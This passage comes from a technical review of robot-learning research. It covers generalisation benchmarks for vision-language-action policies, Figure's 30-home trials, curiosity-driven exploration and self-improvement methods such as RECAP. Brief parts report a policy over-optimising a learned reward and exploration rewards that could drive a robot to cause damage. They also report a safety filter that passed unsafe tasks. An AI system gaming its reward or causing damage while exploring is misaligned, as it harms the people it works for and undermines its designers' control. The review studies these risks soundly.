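The fault may affect another well-known result. Zhou and colleagues report that policies behaved as usual when the instruction was a string of random letters. If that test used the same code, the letters may never have reached the policy. The blank-instruction test by Fei and colleagues is better evidence that policies can ignore language.

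A small model from the company ragento.ai has the best published LIBERO-PRO score for a learned policy. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) generated about 132,600 simulated demonstrations in which they repositioned nearly every object and piece of furniture. They also gave the policy a list of objects and their positions, which a separate vision network extracts from the camera image. The table gives averages over the four task groups, with the corrected instructions. The RageVLA results come from a different evaluation set-up, so differences of a few points mean little.

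| Success on LIBERO-PRO (%) | Unchanged | Reworded | Altered objects | Exchanged positions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.7 | 93 | 92 | 77 | 1 | 20 |
| π0.5 | 96 | 96 | 87 | 27 | 26 |
| RageVLA | 96 | 93 | 72 | 59 | 52 |

RageVLA's overall score is 0.72, or 0.73 for a larger version, compared with 0.53 for π0.5 on the leaderboard. That lead is partly due to the fault, since π0.5's total would be about 0.58 with a corrected score of 0.26 on new tasks.

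RageVLA tolerated larger changes in the object's position than π0.5 did. Singh and Kanjilal moved the object the robot had to pick up in steps of 7 centimetres. At 14 centimetres π0.5 still succeeded in about 60 per cent of rollouts, at 28 centimetres in about 10 per cent and at 35 centimetres in none. At 28 centimetres RageVLA succeeded in 86.5 per cent of rollouts along one axis of the table, but only 49.5 per cent along the other. At 35 centimetres, half of the rollouts were impossible for any policy, for instance because the object was out of reach or the basket was off the table.

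To test whether RageVLA uses its list of objects, Singh and Kanjilal assigned each listed object another object's position without changing the camera images. The success rate in the original scenes fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent. A policy that replayed remembered movements would have been largely unaffected, because those movements were still correct.

RageVLA handles altered objects less well than π0.5 does. Its training data covered a broad range of layouts but never varied colours or textures, and the training in layouts did not carry over to appearance. The results come from a single training run, and the policy has so far worked only in simulation. Its vision network learned from the simulator's exact record of where everything was, which is not available in a real kitchen.

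### Where long tasks break down

A success rate alone does not show which step went wrong in a long job such as emptying a dishwasher. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided simulated kitchen jobs into two or three milestones and recorded how many the robot reached. They first needed jobs that Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 could do reasonably well without disturbance. Only four of 16 candidates passed the threshold of 12 successes in 20 attempts. Loading a dishwasher did not pass, with 9 successes.

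The four remaining jobs were soaking a pan, rinsing a sink, stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce. Wang and colleagues ran each job from 20 starting situations, once undisturbed and once with each of 12 disturbances. Each disturbed run used the same scene and random seed as the undisturbed one, so any difference in starting conditions came from the disturbance.

Without disturbances, the policy succeeded in 73.8 per cent of rollouts. Mild blur in the camera images reduced this to 55 per cent, medium blur to 22.5 per cent and strong blur to zero. Starting with the robot's base slightly out of place lowered the success rate by between 7.5 and 26 percentage points, while dimming the lights made almost no difference to the average.

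The robot also failed earlier as blur increased. Among the rollouts that succeeded without blur and failed with it, 8 of 22 ended before the first milestone with mild blur, 26 of 44 with medium blur, and all 59 with strong blur. A medium change in camera angle lowered average success by as much as mild blur did, but only 4 of its 21 new failures came before the first milestone. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that equal losses can arise at different stages, which is plausible, but 4 of 21 and 8 of 22 are too close to establish a difference. The first missed milestone may also come well after the mistake that caused it, for example if a robot grips the lettuce badly but drops it only on the way to the sink.

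Comparing matched rollouts also reveals changes in individual outcomes that cancel out in the average. With the smallest change in camera angle, four of the 80 pairs went from success to failure and four from failure to success, so average success stayed the same. A household could notice its robot failing at a job it used to do, even if average success across many homes had not changed.

### Changes within successful rollouts

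A robot that drops a bowl, picks it up again and puts it on the plate has succeeded, according to LIBERO. In a real kitchen the bowl might be in pieces. Higham and colleagues therefore examined only the successful rollouts on LIBERO-Plus and measured how the robot had moved. One of their measures is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which they estimate from four successive positions *x* of the hand at intervals of Δt:

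jerk = ‖xₜ₊₃ − 3xₜ₊₂ + 3xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖ / Δt³

High jerk means abrupt motion, which wears out the arm and can unsettle people nearby. The researchers also recorded how long each rollout took and how far the gripper opened and closed in total, since repeated attempts to grasp an object add to that distance.

With a changed camera, π0.5 and VLANeXt, another recent VLA, succeeded about equally often on the Spatial tasks, at 69.7 and 68.0 per cent. But the change typically made π0.5's successful rollouts take 22.5 per cent longer, with 24 per cent more jerk and 38 per cent more gripper movement. For VLANeXt, all three increases were below 5 per cent.

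A robot's behaviour can change noticeably even when its success rate barely falls. New backgrounds reduced π0.5's success on the Spatial tasks from 98.8 to 97.1 per cent, but gripper movement in successful rollouts rose by 26 per cent. That increase probably includes some fumbled grasps, although gripper movement alone doesn't show whether the robot dropped a bowl or hesitated.

Across 63 combinations of policy, task group and disturbance, larger losses of success tended to accompany larger increases in gripper movement, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 would mean a perfect match in order). The success rate therefore gives some warning of rougher behaviour, but not enough to replace measuring it. Higham and colleagues left out failed rollouts, so their figures do not cover the worst movements.

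### A laboratory arm and thirty unfamiliar homes

Physical tests by Chen and colleagues, at two Taiwanese universities, gave similar results to the simulations. The policy trained on a single layout, which mostly failed at unseen positions, still succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with reworded instructions. It succeeded in only 4 of 20 after objects swapped places, and in none of 10 with an unseen object at an unseen position. The tests were independent of any robot manufacturer, but the researchers were comparing this policy with their own training method.

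Figure, a robot manufacturer, ran the largest test in homes. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its humanoid to work there "without any new training". He linked to Figure's account, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. Helix 2.5, the neural network that controls the robot, completed the whole task in 237 of 420 attempts (56 per cent), according to Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*. These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have had no independent peer review.

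Figure set the scoring rules for the robot's three tasks before the trials began, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most a minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold a towel so that the four corners lay within about an inch of each other. To make a bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and leave the fabric smooth. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot only partly finished the task or if a person stepped in for safety.

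Figure described the trials as "zero-shot". The homes and objects were new to the robot, but the jobs were not. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Figure had already used data from other places to train the robot on all three jobs. That data did not include the toys, towels and bedding in the trials. An AI model checked for overlaps, and people reviewed its findings. For each job, Figure used the same fixed weights in every home. The earlier version, Helix 02, had depended on data from the places where it would work.

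Figure also tested how much the pretraining contributed. It first trained Helix 2.5 on Index, a collection of videos of people doing everyday things, recorded with a smartphone app and wearable cameras. The company trained a second policy with the same design and the same data for the three jobs, but without Index. That policy succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts. Леви gives 8.3 per cent, which does not round to 9, so at least one of the figures is inexact or was counted differently.

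Either way, the difference is too large to be chance. However, the comparison policy started from random weights, whereas most VLAs start from a network pretrained on images and text. The trial therefore shows that pretraining on human behaviour is much better than no pretraining, but not how much it adds to pretraining on images and text.

All-or-nothing scoring also makes the improvement look larger than it would if each movement were scored separately. If the robot must put away 14 toys, and succeeds with each one independently with probability *p*, it completes the job with probability p¹⁴. A completion rate of 9 per cent then requires p ≈ 0.84, and 56 per cent requires p ≈ 0.96. On these assumptions, the robot would go from mishandling about one toy in six to about one in 25. That is real progress, but the robot would still leave at least one toy out nearly half the times it did the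 whole job.

The 56 per cent is the robot's score in new homes. Without a matching score from the places where Figure collected its training data for the three jobs, it is unclear how much performance fell. The trials probably also left out much of the disturbance that residents would cause, such as a toddler taking toys back out of the basket, which would make the tidying job considerably harder. Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

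### Robotaxis and the limits of field records

Robotaxis have much more experience of the open world than household robots, and in the United States their operators must report safety defects to the national road-safety regulator. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 robotaxis because they could drive into gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo knew of 16 such collisions, none of which had injured anyone, and had already installed a fix. In December 2025 it issued another recall, for 3,067 vehicles, because they could drive past a stopped school bus while its red lights were flashing.

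Both situations make up a very small share of ordinary driving, so one would expect a learned system to handle them poorly. But the recalls are not proof that a lack of training examples caused the failures. A robotaxi combines neural networks with maps and other software, and a mistake in any of them could cause it to drive past a school bus.

Field records also lack the number of encounters, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Sixteen collisions would be 1 per cent of encounters if the cars had met 1,600 such barriers, but 0.01 per cent if they had met 160,000. If reports double in a year, the software may have become worse, or the company may have put twice as many cars on the road.

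Many failures leave no record. If a car brakes just in time, there is no collision to report, and few families would report a broken glass. Remote operators such as Tau's also prevent failures that the policy alone would have caused. To measure how often that happens, the company would have to log every takeover, the reason for it and how many times the robot attempted the same task without help.

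### What broader training has repaired

Policies have improved most at ignoring changes that do not affect the task. OpenVLA failed in most simulated rollouts when the lighting or background was new, whereas these changes now lower π0.5's score by only a few points. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from broader pretraining, because the two policies also differ in design. Figure's comparison, made in real homes, isolates the effect of pretraining much better, but no other group has repeated it.

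Figure's trials also required the robot to adapt its movements, since no two homes had the same beds, sofas or floor plans, and replaying one recorded path would have failed in almost all of them. Broader pretraining therefore seems to help robots adjust their movements as well as handle things that look different, at least while the task stays the same.

The trials did not test whether the robot could tell from its instruction which job to do. Each set of weights had only one job, so the robot could not mistake a request to fold a towel for a request to make the bed. In simulation, where a single policy has to make such choices, π0.5 fails at new tasks about three times in four. Asking the kitchen robot to leave the baby's bottles on the rack would be a new task of this kind.

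## How robots explore and collect new experience

Robots coped better with unfamiliar conditions when their training data covered more layouts and homes, but people decided what those data should contain. A robot can also gather data itself by trying actions without knowing how they will turn out. Its choices then determine what data the next policy can learn from.

### Acting without knowing the result

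Suppose the kitchen robot can lift the family's stoneware bowl by pinching the rim, which works 70 per cent of the time, or by supporting the base, which works 90 per cent of the time. It has no data on either grip, so it tries each once and from then on uses whichever has the better success rate so far. There is a 0.7 × 0.1 = 7 per cent chance that the rim grip succeeds on the first try and the base grip fails. The base grip's success rate is then zero, while the rim grip's rate stays above zero because it includes one success, so the robot never tries the base grip again. A year of lifting the bowl would add hundreds of recordings, all of the worse grip.

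To avoid this, the robot can pick a grip at random in one attempt out of ten. Half of those random picks will use the rim even after the robot has found that the base grip is better, so its success rate will be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.89 instead of 0.90. That is one extra failed lift per hundred attempts, which hardly matters with a plastic bowl but may be expensive with a stoneware one.

The same loop exists when the policy is a neural network. The policy collects data used to train the next policy, which then collects more data. Unlike in DAgger, no expert supplies the right command, so an exploring robot sees only what happened after the command it chose.

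### Random variation around a known skill

The simplest way to explore is to add small random changes to the commands of a policy that already works fairly well:

a = π_θ(o, l) + σξ

Here ξ is a set of random numbers that average zero, and σ sets how large the changes are. The hand might arrive slightly higher on one attempt and close slightly later on another. The skill improves if training makes the successful variations more likely.

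Adding small random changes to a robot's commands works when a better movement is close to the current one. Independent random changes mostly cancel out. If each command shifts the hand by 1 millimetre in a random direction, a hundred commands typically leave it about 1 centimetre from its path, whereas a hundred shifts in the same direction would move it 10 centimetres. A robot that pinches the rim of a bowl would therefore almost never get its hand underneath the bowl by chance.

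### Rewards for surprise

A reward for finishing a job is no help to a robot that never finishes it by accident. An intrinsic reward is one that the robot computes for itself, for instance for encountering something it failed to predict. This requires a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot will see or what will happen after an action. The reward is the squared difference between prediction and result:

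r = ‖predicted next state − actual next state‖²

When the kitchen robot first opens an unfamiliar drawer, the world model predicts the contents badly, so the reward is high. This reward leads the robot to open drawers without being told to. The model then trains on what the camera recorded. By the tenth opening, its prediction is accurate and the reward is close to zero, so the robot gets more reward from opening a different drawer.

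In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), simulated agents trained only on a curiosity reward learned to play many Atari games. Two such agents playing Pong against each other learned to keep up rallies. The study suggests that curiosity worked so well because game designers arrange levels to lead players onwards, so seeing something new often means making progress. A family's kitchen isn't arranged that way, so a robot could see many new things there without making progress on a task such as putting away glasses.

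### The noisy television

A robot's world model makes prediction errors both because it has more to learn and because some events are random. Learning can remove only the first kind of error. A robot rewarded for prediction error is rewarded for both kinds, so it can keep getting reward by watching a television that shows random noise.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reproduces this problem in a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares. In one half, the agent sees a new set of 200 random binary digits on every visit. The best possible prediction for each digit is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the total squared error is 200 × 0.5² = 50 however long the agent trains. In the other half, the observations are predictable, so the error can fall towards zero. An agent that maximises prediction error will therefore eventually choose the noisy half and stop collecting the data it could learn from.

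The study measured the world model's average error on the predictable half after 35,000 steps. With one curiosity reward that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, the error was still 7.1 (unsquared), about the same as the 7.07 that pure noise produces. With another reward he proposed that year, it was 2.9. This gap would be expected if the first rewarded error and the second rewarded a decrease in error. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes rewarding errors that shrink over time as the first proposed solution to the problem.

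Agents can sometimes escape this trap. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* placed a noisy television in a simulated maze. The television slowed learning drastically, but some agents reached the goal consistently after long enough training. The study also notes that even when the world is not random, prediction errors persist if the agent's world model is weak or its camera sees only part of the scene. For example, a robot in a kitchen may find a person moving behind a closed door as unpredictable as a screen full of noise.

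A version in which the agent holds the remote control is closer to a robot's situation, because the agent's own action produces the noise. The kitchen robot could shake the cutlery drawer and earn a reward each time, because the spoons would land differently with every shake.

*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two other remedies. One counts a state as new only if it is hard to reach from those the agent has already visited in the current attempt. The other, RIDE, rewards actions that change the state a lot, but gives smaller rewards for states the agent keeps revisiting. In a home, rewarding large changes could encourage a robot to cause damage, such as by pulling down a kitchen shelf.

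### Paying for information instead of error

Information gain is the amount by which an observation reduces the robot's uncertainty about how the world works. Let φ stand for one possible description of the world, D for the data so far, and H for uncertainty measured in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. The expected gain from action *a*, whose result is *s′*, is

IG(a) = H(s′ | a, D) − E_φ[H(s′ | a, φ)]

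The first term is the robot's total uncertainty about the result. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the correct description, which comes only from chance. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty that the robot can reduce by learning.

Suppose the robot thinks the bowl is equally likely to be plastic or stoneware, and that its usual lift raises only a plastic one. Before the first lift, its best prediction is 0.5, halfway between "rises" (1) and "stays" (0), so the squared error will be 0.25 either way. The first lift reveals the material, so a second would add no information. The calculation gives a very different result for the screen of 200 random digits.

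| | Reward for prediction error | Total uncertainty (bits) | Uncertainty due to chance (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random screen, every look | 50 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Bowl, first lift | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bowl, second lift | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the reward is prediction error, the robot gets 200 times as much reward from watching the screen as from the first lift, and it continues to get reward from the screen. When the reward is information gain, only the lift is rewarded. The table assumes that the robot already knows the screen is random. If the robot thought the pictures might repeat in a loop, watching them would also earn an information-gain reward until it had ruled that out.

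Nobody can compute this exactly for a world model with millions of weights. A common approximation is to train several networks on the same data and reward the robot for reaching situations where their predictions disagree. On the noisy screen, all of them eventually predict the same grey average, so the disagreement fades. How well this works depends on whether the networks disagree about what they haven't learned. If they all make the same wrong prediction, the robot gets no reward for testing it.

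The robot could also gain information that isn't useful, such as exactly how every tea towel in the house creases. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) therefore analyses curiosity in terms of the value of information, meaning how much an observation helps the agent get reward later. Watching the noisy television has no value in this sense, even though it produces the highest prediction error available.

### Discovering distinct skills

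In skill discovery, the robot learns several different behaviours before anyone gives it a task. At the start of each attempt a program draws a label *z*, say a number from 1 to 8, and the policy receives it as an extra input. Training maximises the mutual information between the label *Z* and the states *S* that the robot reaches, which measures how much the states reveal about the label:

I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

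A second network, *q*, predicts the label z from the state s. The robot's reward is log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that label, here 1/8. If every behaviour leads to the same place, the prediction is no better than chance and the reward is zero. If label 5 always leaves the robot at the window and no other label does, the network can identify it with certainty, and the reward is 3 bits. The robot therefore gets more reward by making its behaviours easier to tell apart. A noisy television gives no reward, because its random pictures contain no information about the label.

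But the formula doesn't measure whether behaviours are useful. Eight ways of holding the hand in the air, each a few centimetres from the next, also score the full 3 bits if the network can distinguish them. To get eight household skills, someone has to decide which differences between states matter.

### Tasks proposed by a language model

Language models can guide that choice, because people have written a good deal about what is worth doing in a kitchen. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) used this knowledge to direct a fleet of wheeled, one-armed robots at Google DeepMind. Each robot drove to a spot near some objects. A vision-language model described the scene, and a language model proposed tasks such as "pick up the stapler". The language model then checked its proposals against written rules, and the system picked one of the remaining tasks at random.

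The rules began with an adapted version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Other rules prohibited tasks that involved living things, sharp objects or electrical equipment, or that required two arms or lifting anything heavier than a book. To test the filter, Ahn and colleagues examined 259 proposed tasks from 64 scenes and judged 31 unsuitable. The filter rejected 17 of those 31, as well as 28 acceptable tasks. The 14 unsuitable tasks it missed were all meant for human operators to carry out by remote control, and the operators refused them.

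Ahn and colleagues tested the rules by prompting the model to propose harmful tasks with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals in view. A filter with the rules rejected 34 of 36 unsafe proposals, compared with 4 of 36 for a filter without them. Because the filter with the rules still passed two unsafe proposals, it needs human supervision, as they acknowledge.

Over seven months, 53 robots in four office buildings recorded about 77,000 episodes with more than 6,650 different instructions. The movements were much less varied than the instructions, because a scripted picking program performed 73,293 of the episodes, or 95 per cent. It succeeded in 21 per cent of them. People steered the robots in 3,060 episodes and succeeded in 82 per cent. RT-2, the only learned policy in use, performed 936 episodes and succeeded in 4.7 per cent, or about 44. The researchers ran it less often because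 it did so badly in these unfamiliar surroundings.

The new data helped later policies only modestly. After training on a mixture that included it, the older policy RT-1 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at wiping, up from 1, and in 3 of 24 attempts at picking things up from different heights, up from none. With so few attempts, either increase could be due to chance. The variety of the data may have limited the improvement, since it left few examples of any one task.

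### Practice with self-judged success

A robot that practises alone also needs to know whether an attempt succeeded. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a network to make this judgement. From recorded demonstrations, it learned to predict *d(o, g)*, the number of steps remaining until the robot reaches goal *g*, given the camera images *o*. The reward for each step is the decrease in that number:

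r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g)

If the predicted number of steps left falls from 12 to 9, the reward is 3. If the robot then loses its grip and the prediction jumps to 30, the reward is −21. An attempt counts as successful when the prediction falls to almost zero. The network that makes these predictions stays fixed while the policy trains, and the policy explores by choosing its actions partly at random.

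Unlike a reward for surprise, this reward cannot be collected indefinitely. Before discounting, the rewards in an attempt add up to the predicted number of steps remaining at the start minus the number remaining at the end, so moving a block back and forth earns nothing in total. However, the reward's usefulness depends on how accurate the predictions are. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that the success rate can fall if practice continues after it peaks, and they suspect that the policy then over-optimises the predicted reward.

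In tests of the method, physical robot arms pushed blocks around a table in response to instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". After about 20 hours of practice on three or four arms, the success rate rose from 62–63 to 87–88 per cent. Practice increased the number of block-pushing episodes by only about 3 per cent. A policy that started with a fifth of the available demonstrations and then practised did much better than one trained on four-fifths of them without practice.

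The researchers then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which had not appeared in the demonstrations or the earlier practice. A banana spins if the arm pushes it in the wrong place. After about eight hours of practice on two arms, success rose from 63 to 85 per cent, and the policy had learned to push at the middle or the tips. This is good evidence that practice can produce a movement that was not in the demonstrations, although the new skill was still a form of pushing.

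One person had to watch all the arms, put back anything that fell off the table, and rearrange a table if nothing had disturbed it for a few minutes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes MEDAL++, a 2023 method that removes much of this work by teaching the robot to undo each task as well as do it. The kitchen robot could practise all night, putting a glass in the cupboard and taking it out again. The method works only for reversible tasks, and the practice would stop if the robot dropped the glass.

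Ghasemipour and colleagues finished their experiments in April 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a policy from 2026 would gain. More recent work has extended practice to robots in service. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites Learning While Deploying, a system that reuses experience across a fleet of robots. The paper also distinguishes between a robot that improves a skill and one that improves how it collects experience. In the second case, for example, a grasping robot's software might find that the data contain too few slips, change what the robot practises, and keep that change for later training. Han and colleagues accept that the revised method helps only if robots with the same starting skills and equal resources learn more with it than with the old one.

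### The case for open-ended experience

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI trained on human examples is limited by what people already know and have recorded. They say that to go further, agents should learn continually from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards that come from the environment instead of from people's prior judgement. Robots have an additional reason to learn this way, because a person who steers an arm remotely may not feel how heavy a bowl is, so even a careful demonstration may not contain the best grip.

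The banana experiment supports part of this argument, since the policy learned on its own where to push. But the reward came from a network trained on human demonstrations to judge progress, so human examples still guided the practice. Ghasemipour and colleagues also found in simulation that the method depended on pretraining with images and text. When the reward network had no such pretraining and few demonstrations, practice brought hardly any improvement.

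An open-ended system does more than practise a given task. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition with two conditions, both relative to an observer. The system's products must be novel, meaning that an observer who stopped learning today would always meet later products that are harder to predict. They must also be learnable, meaning that an observer who watches for longer predicts later products better. A television showing random static fails the second condition, because watching it for longer doesn't help an observer predict the next picture.

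Sheth and colleagues conclude that open-ended AI is inherently unpredictable, and that a safety test may not cover what the system does later. The point about testing follows fairly directly from the definition of open-endedness. But new behaviour is not necessarily harmful, since a robot could keep inventing new ways to fold towels. The danger depends on how many of the possible new behaviours are harmful, and whether people can recognise them in time.

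### Creativity against control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, described this problem earlier as a tension between creativity and control. In ordinary training the designer specifies the result to optimise, but in an open-ended search the designer sets only the incentives and conditions, much as a regulator does for an economy, and the results emerge from them. An incentive can also produce behaviour quite different from what it rewards, as when evolution favoured survival and reproduction yet produced people who use contraception.

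Tighter control makes unwanted discoveries less likely, but it may also prevent useful ones. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim that this conflict is insoluble, and they give examples of both success and failure. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest caused great ecological damage and left the pest unaffected.

For robots, the most pressing part of the problem is what Ecoffet and colleagues call selective discovery, which means finding good behaviours without ever trying a catastrophic one. This is hard because a robot explores to learn what its actions will do, yet it needs some of that knowledge beforehand to avoid a disaster. Some limits, such as a cap on the arm's speed, require little foresight because they work whatever the robot is attempting. But a rule like "Don't break anything the family treasures" requires knowledge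 that the robot may not have until something is broken. AutoRT's filter is meant to make such judgements before the robot moves, but in the ordinary scenes it missed 14 of 31 unsuitable tasks.

### How free the robots were

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues thought open-ended search on physical robots was too expensive to be practical, and expected it to happen in simulation. Physical experiments since then have been affordable partly because they restricted what the robots could do.

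| | AutoRT | Block pushing | Banana pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 53 in total, over 20 at once | 3 or 4 | 2 |
| Duration | 7 months | about 20 hours | about 8 hours |
| Who or what chose the task | A language model, under written rules | A program, from instructions of one type | A program, from nine target positions |
| What chose the movement | A fixed script in 95% of episodes | The learning policy, on a flat surface | The learning policy, on a flat surface |
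| Human supervision | One person per 3–5 mobile robots | One person for all arms | One person for both arms |
| Change in success | Wiping 1/10 to 3/10 | 62–63% to 87–88% | 63% to 85% |

AutoRT gave its robots considerable freedom over which task to attempt but hardly any over how to move. In the pushing experiments, robots had hardly any choice of task but considerable freedom in how they moved.

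Ahn and colleagues also controlled the robots' surroundings in the four office buildings. They kept each robot within set boundaries and removed objects that were unsafe for it to handle. Someone had to keep the robots in sight unless the work area was fenced off. The pushing arms posed less risk, since they could do little more harm than knocking a block onto the floor. Ahn and colleagues scattered toys, cans and other items around some of the rooms and changed them daily, because a robot that proposes tasks from what it sees would otherwise propose mostly office tasks.

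There is even less evidence from physical robots for rewarding surprise, since the experiments described above used games, mazes and a grid. Robots in homes have so far explored little on their own. Nguyen and colleagues call learning "active" if the robot initiates it and "passive" if outside data and control trigger it. By that definition, Tau's operator-led cleaning robots learn passively.

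## How new experience is turned into a changed policy

Recordings of a robot's attempts do not change its policy until someone trains the network on them. RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence, trains on all the attempts and marks each action according to whether it went better than expected. Simply copying every recorded action would teach the network the robot's mistakes too, while copying only the successful attempts would teach it nothing from the failures and would keep any clumsy movements that happened to end well. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole cycle of recording attempts and training on them.

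### One cycle, from attempt to new policy

The cycle starts with a VLA pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. Engineers then train it further on demonstrations of a particular job, such as making espresso. Next, robots attempt the job in the place where they will work. They make some attempts alone and others with an expert watching, who takes over by remote control if something goes wrong. People judge whether each attempt succeeded and reset the scene for the next one.

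A second network, the value model, learns from these recordings to predict how an attempt will turn out. The robot gets a reward of −1 for every step, 0 on finishing successfully and a large penalty on failing. The value V(o) of a situation is the total reward expected from then on, so if success is certain, it is minus the number of steps left. RECAP retrains its value model after every batch of attempts, including the failures, whereas a similar network in the banana-pushing experiment learned only from demonstrations and then stayed fixed.

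The advantage of an action measures how much better the next *n* steps went than the value model had predicted:

A(oₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

Suppose the kitchen robot reaches for a glass, and the value model predicts that putting it away will take 200 more steps, so V = −200. The table shows three ways the next 50 steps might go, assuming a penalty of 1,000 for failure.

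| What happens | Rewards | New value | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm grip, 130 steps left | −50 | −130 | −50 − 130 + 200 = +20 | positive |
| Glass slips, 190 steps left | −50 | −190 | −50 − 190 + 200 = −40 | negative |
| Glass breaks, attempt ends | −1,050 | none | −1,050 + 200 = −850 | negative |

An action gets the positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold separately for each task, and in this example it is zero. Expert corrections get the positive label whatever the value model predicts. Amin and colleagues accept that an expert may not choose the best movement. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot movements it would struggle to find. The robot still has to make its own attempts so that it can learn from its successes and failures.

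The policy then trains on all the data collected so far for the job, with the label added to its input as a few extra words. It learns which actions went with each label in similar situations. When the robot is working, the software always supplies the positive label. The value model isn't needed then, so the robot reacts as quickly as before.

Each round of training starts from the pretrained network instead of the previous round's weights. Amin and colleagues found that this helped stop the policy from drifting over several rounds. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to Nvidia's GR00T for humanoids in shops, does the same. In the Physical Intelligence experiments, a round of training took an average of about 200 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, or one night on 25 of them.

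### Why the label improves the policy

Return to the stoneware bowl, which the robot can lift by the rim or by the base. Suppose 70 per cent of the recorded attempts used the rim and 30 per cent the base, and that 40 per cent of the rim grips and 80 per cent of the base grips got the positive label. The share of base grips among the positive actions is then

P(base | positive) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46

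A policy that learned these frequencies exactly would use the base grip in 46 per cent of attempts when given the positive label, up from 30 per cent. One round therefore makes the robot use the better grip more often while still sometimes using the other, and the next round starts with more examples of the better grip.

In theory, a policy run with the positive label is at least as good as the policies that collected the data. This guarantee assumes the advantages are correct. If the value model scored a spill as progress, RECAP would train the robot to repeat the actions that caused it.

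The label cannot introduce a movement that is missing from the recorded attempts. In this calculation, if no attempt had used the base grip, its share would have stayed at zero. To find new movements, RECAP relies on random variation in the policy's commands and on human corrections. Amin and colleagues themselves call this approach to exploration relatively naive.

### Gains in speed and reliability

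Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a stationary two-armed robot that made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes, jobs that took 5 to 15 minutes. On espresso and the most varied laundry, RECAP more than doubled throughput (successes per hour) and cut the failure rate by about half, compared with a policy trained for the job only on demonstrations. Final success rates were above 90 per cent on every job except the varied laundry.

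Most of the gain in successes per hour on espresso must have come from the robot working much faster. If failures fell by half to at most 10 per cent, they were at most about 20 per cent before, and raising the success rate from 80 to 90 per cent adds only an eighth to successes per hour. Speed and reliability are connected, however, because in box assembly most failures happened when the robot ran out of time.

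The improvement depended on the training method as well as the data. On T-shirts and shorts, two other reinforcement learning methods using the same recordings barely improved on the starting policy. RECAP did worse when the researchers removed the robot's own attempts and kept only demonstrations and corrections.

In a narrower test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt so that the collar ended up centred and facing upwards, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without any human corrections, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that practice can remove a known fault, although 1,200 attempts is a lot of practice for one fault.

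### Fleets that share experience

Several robots can share that practice. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot has published two systems in which a fleet sends its experience to one central computer and receives new weights while it is still working. *SOP* (2026) describes the first, and *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the second and tests it with a larger fleet.

| | RECAP | SOP | Learning while Deploying |
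|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 4 in the T-shirt test | 10 | 16, each with two arms |
| Policies | One per job | One for three groups of tasks | One for eight tasks |
| Data pooled | Demonstrations, attempts and corrections for one job | Demonstrations, attempts and corrections from all robots | The same, plus older policies' attempts and recordings in which people explored failures |
| When robots get new weights | After a batch of hundreds of attempts | At short intervals, between attempts | Every 50 training steps |
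| What people do | Judge success, correct attempts, reset scenes | Correct attempts, reset scenes | Correct attempts, score the tests |

In SOP, new weights usually take seconds to tens of seconds to reach a robot. The robot finishes its current attempt before using them, so that each recording comes from a single policy. The computer gives every task equal weight to keep one task from dominating training. It also adjusts the mixture of old and new data for each task, keeping new data between 20 and 80 per cent of the total.

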